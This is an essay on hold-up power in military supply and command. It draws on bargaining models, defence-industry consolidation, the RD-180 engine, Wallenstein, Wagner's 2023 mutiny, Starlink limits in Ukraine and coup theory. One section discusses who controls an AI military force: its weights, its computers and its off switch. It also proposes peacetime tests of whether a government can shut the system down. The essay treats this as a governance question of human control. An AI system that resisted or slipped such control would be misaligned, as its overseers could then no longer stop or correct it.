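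As Farrell and Klemperer point out, prices that start low and rise later also lead customers who can vary their orders to buy too much in the first period and too little in the second. An air force that bought this way would have a large fleet with too few spare parts.

The model suits weapons well because sellers earn so much of their money after the initial sale. Farrell and Klemperer name spare parts and repairs as a common source of lock-in. They also cite Shane Greenstein's study of the mainframe computers that US federal agencies bought in the 1970s, which were ordinary office machines bought without the pressure of a military threat. Agencies tended to buy again from their previous supplier, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons why the two might suit each other.

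Some switching costs arise only once. A customer that has learned to use two products can move between them without learning again, but transaction costs, such as those of returning rented equipment, recur with every switch. An air force that has trained its crews on two missiles therefore avoids much of the learning cost of switching between them, at least until the crews forget. It must still pay for a new contract and new safety tests each time.

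### Fewer companies to turn to

All of this assumes that a rival is still in business in the second period. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the rival's offer stops the first firm from charging more than c₂ + s. Without a rival, the price is limited only by what the service is worth to the customer, which in wartime may be almost any sum the treasury can raise.

American defence companies merged rapidly after the Cold War. OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022) summarises a Pentagon report which counted 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defence in the 1990s and five by 2022. Three sources supplied 90 per cent of the country's missiles. The change looks smaller when measured by money, as the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000,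 according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). But the Pentagon also buys food, fuel and office cleaning, which have plenty of suppliers. The missile figure is a better indicator of hold-up power, because those suppliers cannot replace a missile maker.

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that other, neglected trends mattered at least as much to the mergers as the 1993 Pentagon dinner that people often blame. At that dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, officials told company heads that falling budgets could not support them all. The paper disputes that the industry would have stayed as it was without that policy. If the paper is right, a friendlier attitude towards small firms will not by itself bring the lost rivals back.

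*The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2018) provides the best evidence on how the mergers affected contracts. It found that as markets became more concentrated, the Pentagon spent a larger share of its money on contracts awarded without competition or after a single bid. The Pentagon also moved from fixed-price contracts towards cost-plus ones, like General Motors' contract with Fisher Body.

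Yet Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems. They infer that the government, often the only customer, was strong enough to keep the companies from using their new power. This fits the bargaining model, in which a supplier with no other buyer has a large R. The government's strength as a buyer is some comfort in peacetime but less in a war, when D rises. Prices also don't measure how long the country would wait if one of three missile makers stopped work.

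### Eleven years to replace a rocket engine

The RD-180 is a Russian engine that powered the first stage of the American Atlas V rocket. Lockheed Martin chose it in 1996, when Russian engineers badly needed work and no American company made anything comparable. An early deal covered 101 engines for about $1 billion, or roughly $10 million each. The Pentagon first wanted an American factory able to build the engine under licence. The plan lapsed because a production line would have been expensive and the Russian maker, Energomash, was delivering good engines on time.

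By 2014 Atlas V was carrying many of America's spy and missile-warning satellites. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Boeing, now operated the rocket. After Russia annexed Crimea that March, the United States imposed sanctions. On 13 May Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister himself under sanctions, announced that Russia would no longer supply the rocket's engine for military launches.

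| Date | Step | Months since the threat |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Rogozin threatens to end supply for military launches | 0 |
| September 2014 | ULA and the rocket company Blue Origin agree to develop a new engine, the BE-4, and expect a first flight in 2019 | 4 |
| December 2014 | Congress orders the Pentagon to develop a domestic engine by 2019 and restricts the use of Russian ones | 7 |
| September 2018 | ULA formally chooses the BE-4 for its new rocket, Vulcan | 52 |
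| August 2021 | ULA has all the RD-180s it still needs in storage | 87 |
| October 2022 | Blue Origin delivers the first pair of engines for flight | 101 |
| January 2024 | Vulcan flies for the first time | 116 |
| March 2025 | The US Space Force certifies Vulcan for military satellites | 130 |
| August 2025 | Vulcan launches its first national-security mission | 135 |

After Congress ordered a replacement, it took more than ten years to get a certified rocket. The engine took about eight years from the agreement to the first delivery for flight. The new BE-4 burns methane instead of the kerosene used by the old RD-180, so ULA could not fit it to the existing rocket and had to build a new one, Vulcan. The Air Force committed up to $967 million to that project in 2018. On Vulcan's second flight, in October 2024, a nozzle broke off one of its solid-fuel boosters, which delayed certification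 even though the new main engines worked.

ULA could have kept the old rocket by using an engine closer to the original, which another American company, Aerojet Rocketdyne, was developing. Copying the RD-180 itself would have been difficult. American engineers had Russian technical documents, but they lacked practice in making the metals and coatings that survive the engine's hot, oxygen-rich gas, and a right to the drawings would not have given them that practice.

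But eleven years overstates how long the country would have gone without launches. ULA had about 15 engines in stock in May 2014, enough for roughly two years. Some satellites could have moved to Delta IV, a more expensive American rocket, and the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 for military missions in May 2015. A panel advising the Pentagon estimated in 2014 that losing the RD-180 would, at worst, delay 31 missions and cost about $5 billion. That sum roughly corresponds to the break-up cost, D, in the bargaining model, and was about five times the price of the original 101 engines.

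Rogozin made the threat in response to sanctions, not to get a higher price, and Russia did not carry it out. ULA received two more engines in August 2014. Russia also had something to lose, because Energomash needed the income. The United States relented too. A federal judge temporarily barred payments to Energomash in April 2014 because they might break the sanctions on Rogozin, but lifted the order eight days later, after government departments said they knew of no violation. Congress loosened its restrictions in 2015, and ULA ordered 20 more engines that December to cover the years until Vulcan was ready, even though the United States was trying to stop relying on the Russian supplier.

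Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, finally announced an end to engine deliveries in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Vulcan was still almost two years from its first flight, but ULA already had the last of its RD-180s in a warehouse in Alabama.

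## Does it matter who owns the force?

The United States can order its own air force to fly because it owns the aircraft and employs the pilots, but it could not order Energomash's Russian factory to keep supplying rocket engines. Nearly every government owns its army's equipment and employs its soldiers. The reason is not entirely obvious, since a general on the public payroll can refuse an order just as a contractor can.

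### The argument for keeping armies public

Hart and colleagues give the standard economic answer. In their model, a manager runs a facility owned by either the government or the manager. The manager can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lowers quality, and for ways to improve quality. No contract can describe these changes in advance, and the owner decides whether each one goes ahead. If a change needs the other side's agreement, the two split the gain equally, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

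Suppose a company guards a missile base and can save $10 million by training the guards less. The base becomes less safe, which the government values as a loss of $8 million. If the company owns the base, it keeps the $10 million and the government bears the loss. The company would therefore spend up to $10 million on developing such a scheme, although the country gains only $2 million from it. If the government owns the base, the manager would need permission to cut the training, so the two sides would bargain over the $2 million gain and the manager would get at most $1 million.

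Public ownership also discourages good ideas. If the company thinks of an improvement worth 10, it can sell the idea to the government and keep 5. A public manager's share depends on λ, the fraction of the idea's value that the government would lose without that manager. An irreplaceable manager (λ = 1) also gets 5. If the government could get half of the value with somebody else (λ = 0.5), the manager gets only 2.5.

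Private ownership works best where new ideas matter and cost cutting does little harm, or where a contract can limit the harm. Hart and colleagues put weapons production in this group because a government can specify how a weapon must perform. The Pentagon's lack of repair data for the F-35 suggests that Hart and colleagues were too confident about upkeep.

Foreign policy is their example of the opposite case. If a private company ran the State Department under a contract that set a policy towards each country, the government would have to renegotiate whenever circumstances changed, as they did when Russia renounced communism. The company could charge for every change in policy. A public employee could charge much less, because the government could hire someone else.

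They also consider a sceptic's reply that the government could auction the contract for a vast sum, on the understanding that the winner would regularly hold the government up afterwards. This resembles the early discount in Farrell and Klemperer's model, which repays the customer in advance for later overcharging. In the earlier bargaining example, the provider could demand 130 in peacetime and 610 in a crisis. If the winner could make one demand, equally likely to be either size, a bidder should offer about 370 for the right to make it.

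Hart and colleagues answer that there may be no bidder rich enough. A bidder could not simply borrow the money either. Once it had the loan, it could threaten not to hold up the government unless the bank accepted a smaller repayment, and a bank that foresaw this would refuse to lend. Another difficulty is that, in their model of corruption, a company will pay a bribe for a contract that gives it bargaining power later. Some of the price of that power may therefore go to the politician who awards the contract instead of to the treasury.

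One argument for public ownership of the police and armed forces is that it lets the government act sooner against a threat. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid, or even threaten to use them against the country. A general with access to publicly owned weapons could try the same thing, but the government could dismiss him as soon as it suspected him. With a private owner, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

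The right to dismiss lets the government reduce the break-up cost by choosing when to act, such as in a quiet month when protection is worth less and a deputy is ready to take over. The contrast with private owners is slightly overstated, because a contract can also let the government cancel without alleging a breach, as American defence contracts commonly do. However, cancelling would not give the government the weapons. Hart and colleagues spend only about a page on armed forces and test none of this against cases.

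Williamson gave a different reason for public control in *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999). He argued that some transactions of state, with foreign affairs as his main example, depend above all on "probity", meaning loyalty and rectitude. A president needs diplomats to report truthfully and carry out policies they dislike, which matters much more than saving money on embassies. He thought that weak financial incentives, close administrative control and secure careers suited this work, although they would make an ordinary business inefficient.

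The two arguments conflict over job security. Hart and colleagues argue that a public employee has little hold-up power because the government can easily find another. Williamson's loyal official has a secure career and spends decades learning the work, which makes him harder to replace. A submarine captain who takes fifteen years to produce is Williamson's kind of employee, and the navy depends much more on his loyalty than on its power to dismiss him.

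### Wallenstein, 1625–1634

Emperor Ferdinand II could not afford the army he needed in the Thirty Years' War. In 1625 the Bohemian nobleman Albrecht von Wallenstein offered to raise one largely on credit. Wallenstein borrowed through the banker Hans de Witte, and his colonels advanced money to recruit their own regiments. The army recovered its costs by levying payments on the lands it occupied. By 1630 it had more than 100,000 men on paper, and Ferdinand had repaid part of his debt by giving Wallenstein the duchy of Mecklenburg.

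The princes who elected the emperor hated the levies and feared Wallenstein. In August 1630, at Regensburg, they persuaded Emperor Ferdinand to dismiss him, and Wallenstein left quietly. Ferdinand thus removed a commander before any open breach, as Hart and colleagues recommend, even though Wallenstein was closer to a contractor than to an official.

Ferdinand dismissed Wallenstein a few weeks after King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden landed on the Baltic coast. In September 1631 the Swedes routed the main Catholic army at Breitenfeld, and in November their Saxon allies took Prague, so Ferdinand had to ask Wallenstein to come back.

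In December 1631 Wallenstein agreed to raise a new army, but for only three months, so Ferdinand had to bargain with him again in the spring, as the Swedes were advancing into Bavaria. Wallenstein accepted the full command in April 1632. No reliable text of the agreement survives, and historians doubt the most extravagant versions. He clearly gained wide authority over the army and over negotiations with Saxony, and Ferdinand pledged him the duchy of Glogau to replace Mecklenburg, which Wallenstein had lost to the Swedes. This is one of the clearest hold-ups of the seventeenth century, although Wallenstein may also have been reluctant to return.

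By late 1633 Wallenstein was negotiating with Emperor Ferdinand's enemies on his own account and had refused to fight a winter campaign that Vienna wanted. In January 1634 his senior officers signed a pledge at Pilsen to stand by him. Ferdinand responded with a secret order, dated 24 January, removing Wallenstein from command, and his agents spent the next few weeks winning over the leading generals. He made the charge of treason public on 18 February. A week later, a group of mostly Irish and Scottish officers killed Wallenstein at Eger, in western Bohemia. Ferdinand rewarded the generals and the killers largely with Wallenstein's own estates.

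The army kept fighting under the emperor's son and, with Spanish help, beat the Swedes at Nördlingen that September. Wallenstein had been very hard to replace in 1631, when Ferdinand needed someone to create an army, but he was much easier to replace once the regiments existed and their colonels would obey somebody else. Ferdinand gained control without buying any new property, because the colonels decided he was a safer paymaster than Wallenstein.

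### Wagner, 2023

The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. By early 2023 it was leading Russia's assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut with tens of thousands of men, many recruited from prisons. The state paid nearly all of Wagner's costs. President Vladimir Putin later said the government had spent 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, on Wagner's pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. Yet Russian law did not recognise private military companies, so no ordinary contract set out what Wagner owed the state in return.

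Wagner and the defence ministry could each hurt the other. Wagner depended on the ministry for shells, and in February Prigozhin accused it of withholding them. On 5 May he announced that Wagner would leave Bakhmut on 10 May unless it received more ammunition. Two days later he said that the ministry had promised to send more. He soon complained that too few shells had arrived, but Wagner stayed, and on 20 May he declared the city taken.

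Three weeks later, on 10 June, the ministry made its own demand, ordering all "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by 1 July. The contracts would have given the ministry residual control rights it had never had over Wagner, including the right to replace Prigozhin. The order came just after Wagner had finished its main task and handed its positions to the regular army, when a quarrel would do Russia less harm. Prigozhin refused, and on 13 June Putin publicly supported the order.

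On 23 June Prigozhin began a mutiny. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. He turned back the next evening after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus brokered a deal. Prosecutors would drop the charges, Prigozhin would move to Belarus, and his fighters could sign state contracts or follow him. In July Wagner handed over its tanks and thousands of other weapons. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, and the Kremlin denied killing him.

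Hart and colleagues were right that the private owner of an army would use an emergency to make demands. But the Wagner case also shows that taking control late can be dangerous. The ministry gave Wagner's owner three weeks' notice that he would lose his company, which left him with little to lose by fighting. Ferdinand, by contrast, told Wallenstein nothing until Wallenstein's generals had changed sides. The power to dismiss a suspect commander helps only if his soldiers will accept the dismissal, and a government that waits until it has to ask them to do so has already lost some of its control.

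### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022–2026

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink began two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help. Musk's company SpaceX switched on its satellite internet service and sent terminals within days. *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine's allies have since paid for the subscriptions and for tens of thousands of terminals. SpaceX still owns the network, which now has more than 10,000 satellites.

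That autumn, Musk refused to extend the service's coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. SpaceX also asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which it estimated at almost $400 million for the next year. Musk withdrew the request after it became public, and the Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023. The request could be seen as a hold-up, or as a company's fair response to a donation that had grown far beyond what it expected.

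By 2026 Ukraine was using both Starlink, the commercial service, and Starshield, the version built for governments and national security. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that SpaceX introduced speed limits early that year to stop Russian drones from using Starlink terminals. Ukraine's drones could still fly fast because their terminals had access to Starshield.

On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, then rose again. Russia's Shahed attack drones fly at about 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that loses its connection at 160 can hardly catch one. Ukrainian officials said the limits also disrupted strikes on Russian supply lines.

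The US government was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American officials had complained about the attacks at a meeting in Miami on 9 October. According to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky saw the limits as retaliation by President Donald Trump and Musk for his refusal to stop. If he was right, the hold-up was meant to force a policy change rather than extract money. Nobody has published evidence that settles the question, partly because the possible culprits blame each other.

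Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, The Straits Times reported. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so only the military or the president could limit it. According to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied on 20 October that Washington had ordered nothing and that the provider could set such limits under its terms of service.

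The next day, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the limits to Musk's decision, as did Wall Street Journal sources cited in Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). Accounts differed on whether Musk had spoken to Trump beforehand. The New York Times reported that Trump had phoned Musk and asked him to restore access, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Ordered Musk to Restore Starlink Access in Ukraine Amid Russian Strikes*. Trump denied speaking to Musk.

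Hegseth's statement matters most for the theory of ownership. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer and has bought some dedicated satellites, but the service for Ukraine also runs over SpaceX's commercial network. If Hegseth was right, the Pentagon had spent billions of dollars without acquiring the right to decide how fast a Ukrainian drone may fly. If Musk was right, the US government held the residual control rights. Ukraine lacks those rights in either case. If both the company and the government can stop the service, a deal with one doesn't protect Ukraine from the other.

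Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that full speeds had returned, and credited direct talks and Zelensky's firmness. *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) reported that the limits were back by 13 November and that senators were demanding to know who had ordered them. Musk again denied deliberately slowing the service.

Ukraine's contract with the US government for Starshield also runs out in 2027, and Kyiv urgently wants talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reported that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 2 December that Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine because contracts were unfinished. That is hard to reconcile with a contract lasting into 2027, unless he meant a new or wider agreement.

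The alternatives are limited. An executive at Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, estimated that the firm's workaround supplied 15 to 20 per cent of Starshield's capability at a higher cost, according to InternetUA's *Вийти з орбіти Маска* (2026). That corresponds to a reserve share, r, of at most 0.2, but only for one company's weapons. InternetUA also cites a Ukrainian officer who said that the military had struck the Crimean bridge using its own communications, but a single well-prepared raid is much easier to support than thousands of users every day.

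*How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) describes the larger substitutes. The Franco-British OneWeb network has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals are heavy and cost up to $10,000. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its own system, IRIS², until 2029. Ukraine has tested the first satellite for its own network. Two of these substitutes still depend partly on SpaceX, the company they are meant to replace. Ukraine's satellite went into orbit on a SpaceX rocket, and OneWeb is preparing to launch its next 32 satellites with SpaceX.

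SpaceX may also lose customers if it restricts the service. Other NATO countries now want their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). But losing sales in 2029 would do little to help a Ukrainian drone crew that loses service in 2026.

### Skill that nobody can own

The main objection to the ownership argument is that a government can own every ship and aircraft and still depend on people it cannot own. The same difficulty appears in the model of Hart and colleagues, where an irreplaceable public manager gets as large a share of the gains from bargaining as a private one. General Motors had this problem with the Fisher brothers in 1934.

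Owning the equipment helps the government a little. Suppose the government owns all the equipment in the basic bargaining example, where the provider can demand 130. If the provider owned it instead, the government would have to buy more when it switched, so the switching cost might rise from 40 to 140. The provider could also hire the equipment out elsewhere, so its loss from leaving might fall from 20 to nothing. The provider could then demand (380 − 0)/2 = 190. On these invented figures, public ownership reduces the demand by 60. The remaining 130 comes mostly from the two years needed to train replacements.

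The argument about early dismissal has the same limit, because the power to dismiss is much weaker against officers who act together than against a single commander. Hart and colleagues imagine a government firing one errant general, whose deputy can take over the next morning. Firing most of an officer corps would itself cause the loss of protection that the government feared.

Unlike General Motors, governments can forbid soldiers to resign and imprison those who refuse orders, which raises the provider's loss, R. But a court martial that keeps a pilot on the base cannot make him fly well, and it depends on other officers to convict him. Williamson's emphasis on loyalty therefore seems closer to how armies work than the model's emphasis on property.

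### What would it mean to own an AI force?

An AI system's skill is easier to own than a pilot's because it lies mostly in the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Unlike Emperor Ferdinand II, who could not duplicate his general Wallenstein, a government with a copy of the weights can run the same system on as many computers as it can afford.

But weights alone may be little more useful than the RD-180's drawings were to American engineers. Someone has to connect the model to radars and weapons, correct its mistakes and update it when the enemy changes tactics. If only the developer's staff can do that, the government can keep the system running after a quarrel, but it will work less well each month. The developer would have less leverage than a company that could switch everything off at once, and the government would have some time to train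 its own engineers.

Control also depends on who owns the computers. A government that runs a model in its own data centre can stop it by cutting the power, and the developer cannot shut it down remotely unless the software needs the developer's permission to start. If the model runs in the developer's data centre, the government can use it only while the developer allows it, much as Ukraine depends on the provider of its terminals.

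The right to change the system and switch it off comes closest to what economists mean by residual control. Hart and colleagues similarly say in a footnote about prisons that the right to use the building may matter more than who owns it. With an AI force, whoever holds this right in law must also be able to use it in practice. A contract may let a ministry alter the model's instructions, but that right is of little use if only the developer holds the passwords or knows how to retrain the model.

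A government with complete control of the off switch can shut down a system it distrusts, much as Ferdinand dismissed Wallenstein in 1630, but it still needs something to defend the country the next day. A ministry could measure its control in peacetime by cutting off the developer's access for a month, having its own staff make one substantial change to the system, and recording which parts of the force stop working.

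## When being needed makes an army less dangerous

When a ministry spends a month proving it can run its defences without the usual provider, it also shows that provider how easily the government could dismiss it. This may be dangerous if the provider is an army, because soldiers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to seize power before that happens.

### Why a new democracy may be unable to pay enough

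*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a country ruled by a rich elite. The elite can build an army to suppress demands for democracy, but the army may then seize power itself. If repression fails, the new elected government inherits an army whose main job was to prevent democracy. The government has no use for this army and will disband it as soon as it can, as Costa Rica did with its army in 1949. In the basic model, disbanding the army takes one period, treated here as a year.

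During that year the soldiers can attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability γ. If it succeeds, they receive w a year under military rule from then on. If it fails, they become civilians and earn a, just as they would have done after the army closed. The soldiers value a dollar next year at β times a dollar now, and they forfeit the current year's pay if they rebel. To keep them loyal, the government must therefore pay each soldier at least

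β/(1 − β) × γ(w − a)

Economists call this an efficiency wage, pay set high enough that misbehaving is not worth the risk of losing it. Suppose w is $100,000, a is $50,000 and β is 0.9. Military rule would bring a soldier an extra $50,000 a year, which is worth $450,000 today. A one-in-five chance of that is worth $90,000, so the government has to pay $90,000 for a year's loyalty.

If the coup had a 30 per cent chance of success, the price would be $135,000 each, which the government cannot afford. A junta in this model already taxes as heavily as it usefully can and gives all the money to the soldiers, so $100,000 each is the most that anyone can pay them. The soldiers therefore attempt the coup. A lasting promise of good pay would have left both sides better off, but the soldiers would not believe it, because the government would break it a year later.

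The old elite did not have this problem, because it expected to go on needing its soldiers. With the same figures and a one-in-five chance of a coup succeeding, it could have kept them loyal by paying each $54,000 a year, barely more than they would earn as civilians.

### What a foreign threat changes

Acemoglu and colleagues then add a foreign enemy that would invade if the country had no army, leaving everyone worse off than under a junta. Each year the threat ends with probability λ. Until it does, even an elected government will keep the army, so soldiers can believe its promise to go on paying them. Proposition 8 states that the government can prevent a coup if and only if

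γ ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − β(1 − λ)) / (βλ)] × [w / (w − a)]

The right-hand side is the highest chance of success at which the government can still afford the soldiers' loyalty. This limit rises when the threat is likely to last longer, when soldiers care less about the future, and when civilian life pays nearly as well as military rule. With β = 0.9 and w/(w − a) = 2, it is about 0.22 if the threat is sure to end after a year (λ = 1) and about 0.42 if the threat has a one-in-ten chance of ending each year (λ = 0.1).

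The last two columns of the table use the wage formula in Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's *Online Appendixes for "A Theory of Military Dictatorships"* (2009) and assume that a coup has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. "Extra pay" is the present value of what soldiers receive above civilian income until the threat ends.

| Chance that the threat ends each year (λ) | Average length of threat | Highest coup chance the government can afford to prevent | Yearly pay needed | Total extra pay per soldier |
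|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.22 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.24 | $84,000 | $63,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.31 | $76,000 | $94,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.42 | $72,000 | $114,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.64 | $68,000 | $127,000 |

In a safe country, the government could not afford to prevent the 30 per cent coup. If the country faced a threat that lasted ten years on average, preventing the coup would cost $87,000 a year. Soldiers accept less each year when the government needs them, but they receive nearly three times as much altogether. Being indispensable therefore wins them concessions and also keeps them out of politics.

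Like the suppliers described by Klein and colleagues, the soldiers behave well as long as they expect future business. But if they expect no more, they may be able to seize the government, which a supplier cannot do.

The model assumes that if a coup fails while the threat lasts, the army stays in place and can try again, and nobody goes to prison. A government that could punish the ringleaders without losing the army could pay less than these amounts.

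A government may keep needing its army for reasons other than a foreign threat. The same reasoning applies, more loosely, when the government is training a substitute, because λ then also includes the chance that the substitute will be ready. If an army expecting ten more years of work learns that its replacement has an even chance of being ready each year, the threshold falls from 0.42 to about 0.24. Training a replacement weakens the army's bargaining position, but it can also give the army a reason to rebel. Wagner's mutiny in 2023 fits this pattern.

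### Calm soldiers can still bargain

In Proposition 8, soldiers can threaten only a coup. They cannot refuse to fight an invader, and the government sets their pay without negotiating. Their wage is therefore the least that will keep them from seizing power. A hold-up demand, backed by a threat not to fight, could raise it further.

In the earlier bargaining example, a crisis raised the provider's demand, but in the coup model, a longer threat lowers the yearly pay that soldiers need to stay loyal. A country with a powerful and persistent enemy may therefore have generals who don't want to govern but bargain hard over the budget. Good pay would make their demands somewhat smaller because soldiers would lose more by leaving, which increases R, the provider's own loss.

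### Keeping the army weak, or giving it a hold over the ruler

A government without a foreign enemy has other ways to guard against a coup. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study how a government should build its army when it knows that a strong one may overthrow it. According to the summary of their result in Amegashie's *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (2014), a ruler who can commit to future pay offers an efficiency wage, while one who cannot make that commitment keeps the army too small to attempt a coup. But an army that small may also be too weak to defend the capital.

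Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, proposes a way to make promises believable without an enemy. A leader who answers to nobody can recruit little support, because supporters expect him to break his promises once he has won. He can recruit more if he organises them into a court that can depose him when he cheats one of them. A council of senior officers with a legal veto over cuts to their pensions might work the same way for an army. But it would also give the officers the kind of power that a government worried about hold-up is trying to avoid.

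Milan Svolik's work on dictatorships gives less reason to think that an army is safer when it is needed. In his model, rulers depend on soldiers to put down mass opposition, and the soldiers use that dependence to demand favourable policies. They may stage a coup if they believe the ruler has broken the bargain. Amegashie notes that in this model the military may also oust the leader when the threat is severe enough. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect soldiers in constant demand to be easy to satisfy, whereas Svolik expects them to ask for more and watch closely for cheating. Both could be true of the same army if it has secure work but cannot see what the ruler is planning.

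### Would the plotters want to inherit the war?

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that governments are as unable to commit as Acemoglu and colleagues assume. They argue that an army takes time to disband, and that while it exists, the danger of a coup gives the government a good reason to keep paying it. Proposition 8 partly answers this objection, because an army that is slow to disband has much the same effect as a threat that is slow to end. The objection still applies to the basic model, where a one-year delay is the soldiers' only security.

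In their own model, which involves no broken promises, a general who overthrows the ruler also takes over the ruler's enemies, so he gains less from a coup when the enemy is strong. Suppose ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth 0.25, and he loses 0.3 by attempting a coup. His forces give him an 80 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler. Against a weak enemy, they also give him an 80 per cent chance of winning the war that follows, so rebelling gains him 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.44. This is more than the 0.3 he loses, so he rebels. Against an enemy four times as strong, his chance of winning the war falls to 50 per cent. Rebelling then gains him only 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.275, so he stays loyal.

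If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can always prevent a coup by giving the general few enough resources to keep him loyal. A coup becomes possible when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she expects a strong enemy, she will equip him to fight it, and if the enemy turns out to be weak, he will use those forces against her. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about threats more than from the threats themselves. The army's intelligence officers can keep the budget high by exaggerating the danger, but the larger budget also makes a coup easier.

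Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can betray a ruler without attempting a coup, by refusing to fight a popular uprising or a rebellion. A competent army is especially likely to do this because the next government will probably need it too. Such an army has a strong reason to defend the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the old regime.

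Standing idle is much closer to hold-up than a coup is, because the soldiers' power comes from refusing to act. Amegashie gives the example of Egypt in 2011, when the army chose not to use force against the crowds demanding President Hosni Mubarak's removal and remained in place after he fell.

In Amegashie's own model, a ruler in this position may have to pay a weak army more than a strong one. As a simplified illustration, suppose fighting a revolt costs the army 10. If the army can reduce the rebels' chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, it will fight as long as keeping the ruler is worth at least 25 to it. If it can reduce the chance only to 40 per cent, keeping him must be worth at least 50. The bargaining formula in the earlier sections gives the opposite result because there the ruler pays for what the army contributes, whereas here he pays enough to make fighting worthwhile for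 the army. At some point a ruler would do better to stop paying a weak army and risk facing a revolt without its help.

### The evidence on threats and coups

Two statistical studies support the idea that danger keeps soldiers loyal. Piplani and Talmadge (2015) found that coups are less likely while a country is at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli (2014) found the same for international crises, as McMahon and Slantchev report. Arbatli and Arbatli explain their result partly by the argument behind Proposition 8, that a crisis makes a ruler's promises to the army more believable. Piplani and Talmadge give a simpler explanation, that officers at war have fewer opportunities to plot and cannot be sure who would join them. McMahon and Slantchev's theory predicts the same pattern, because the ruler and the general learn from a war how strong the enemy is. The results are therefore better evidence about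 whether wars prevent coups than about why.

Leon (2009), in *Soldiers or Bureaucrats*, compared the share of years each country was at war between 1965 and 1999 with the frequency of its coups. Coups were rarest in countries that were hardly ever at war and in those at war very often, and most common in between. The pattern also appeared over five-year intervals, after Leon allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them.

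Leon explains the pattern with a politician who decides how a general spends his time. If war is unlikely, she can let him run airports, banks or road-building, which he enjoys, and his neglected army is too weak for a coup. If war is very likely, he would rather prepare for it than govern. If the risk of war is moderate, she needs a capable army but he would still prefer to make policy, so he has both the means and the motive to take over. By this explanation, a government that moves from safety to moderate danger should expect a higher risk of a coup. However, Leon's measure of war includes civil wars, and a coup can cause a war as well as result from one.

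Political scientists disagree about which threats matter. Michael Desch argued in 1999 that civilians control their armies best when the main danger is foreign and worst when it is domestic. McMahon and Slantchev find it unclear why the two kinds of threat should have such different effects. One possible reason, based on Paine's argument, is that an army can often survive a change of government at home, while a foreign conqueror is more likely to disband it.

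Some well-known cases do not fit these arguments well. Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, though it remained hostile to Israel throughout. Malian soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, and the rebels captured the main northern towns within weeks. Pakistan has faced a threat from India since independence, yet Ayub Khan, Zia-ul-Haq and Pervez Musharraf all established military regimes there. Proposition 8 is consistent with Pakistan's coups if the army is so united that a coup is almost certain to succeed. With the figures used here, the threat would have to last at least 36 years on average for the government to be able to afford to prevent a coup that was sure to work.

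The evidence that good pay keeps soldiers loyal also doesn't separate pay from other military spending. Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that better-funded armies stage fewer coups. McMahon and Slantchev object that military spending covers tanks and civilian contractors as well as salaries, and that only the salaries are an efficiency wage.

A war in progress probably makes a coup less likely, but a long rivalry without much fighting offers little protection against one. A government in such a rivalry may be paying for an army that is large enough to overthrow it but lacks the loyalty that a war would bring.

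### Soldiers, careers and AI forces

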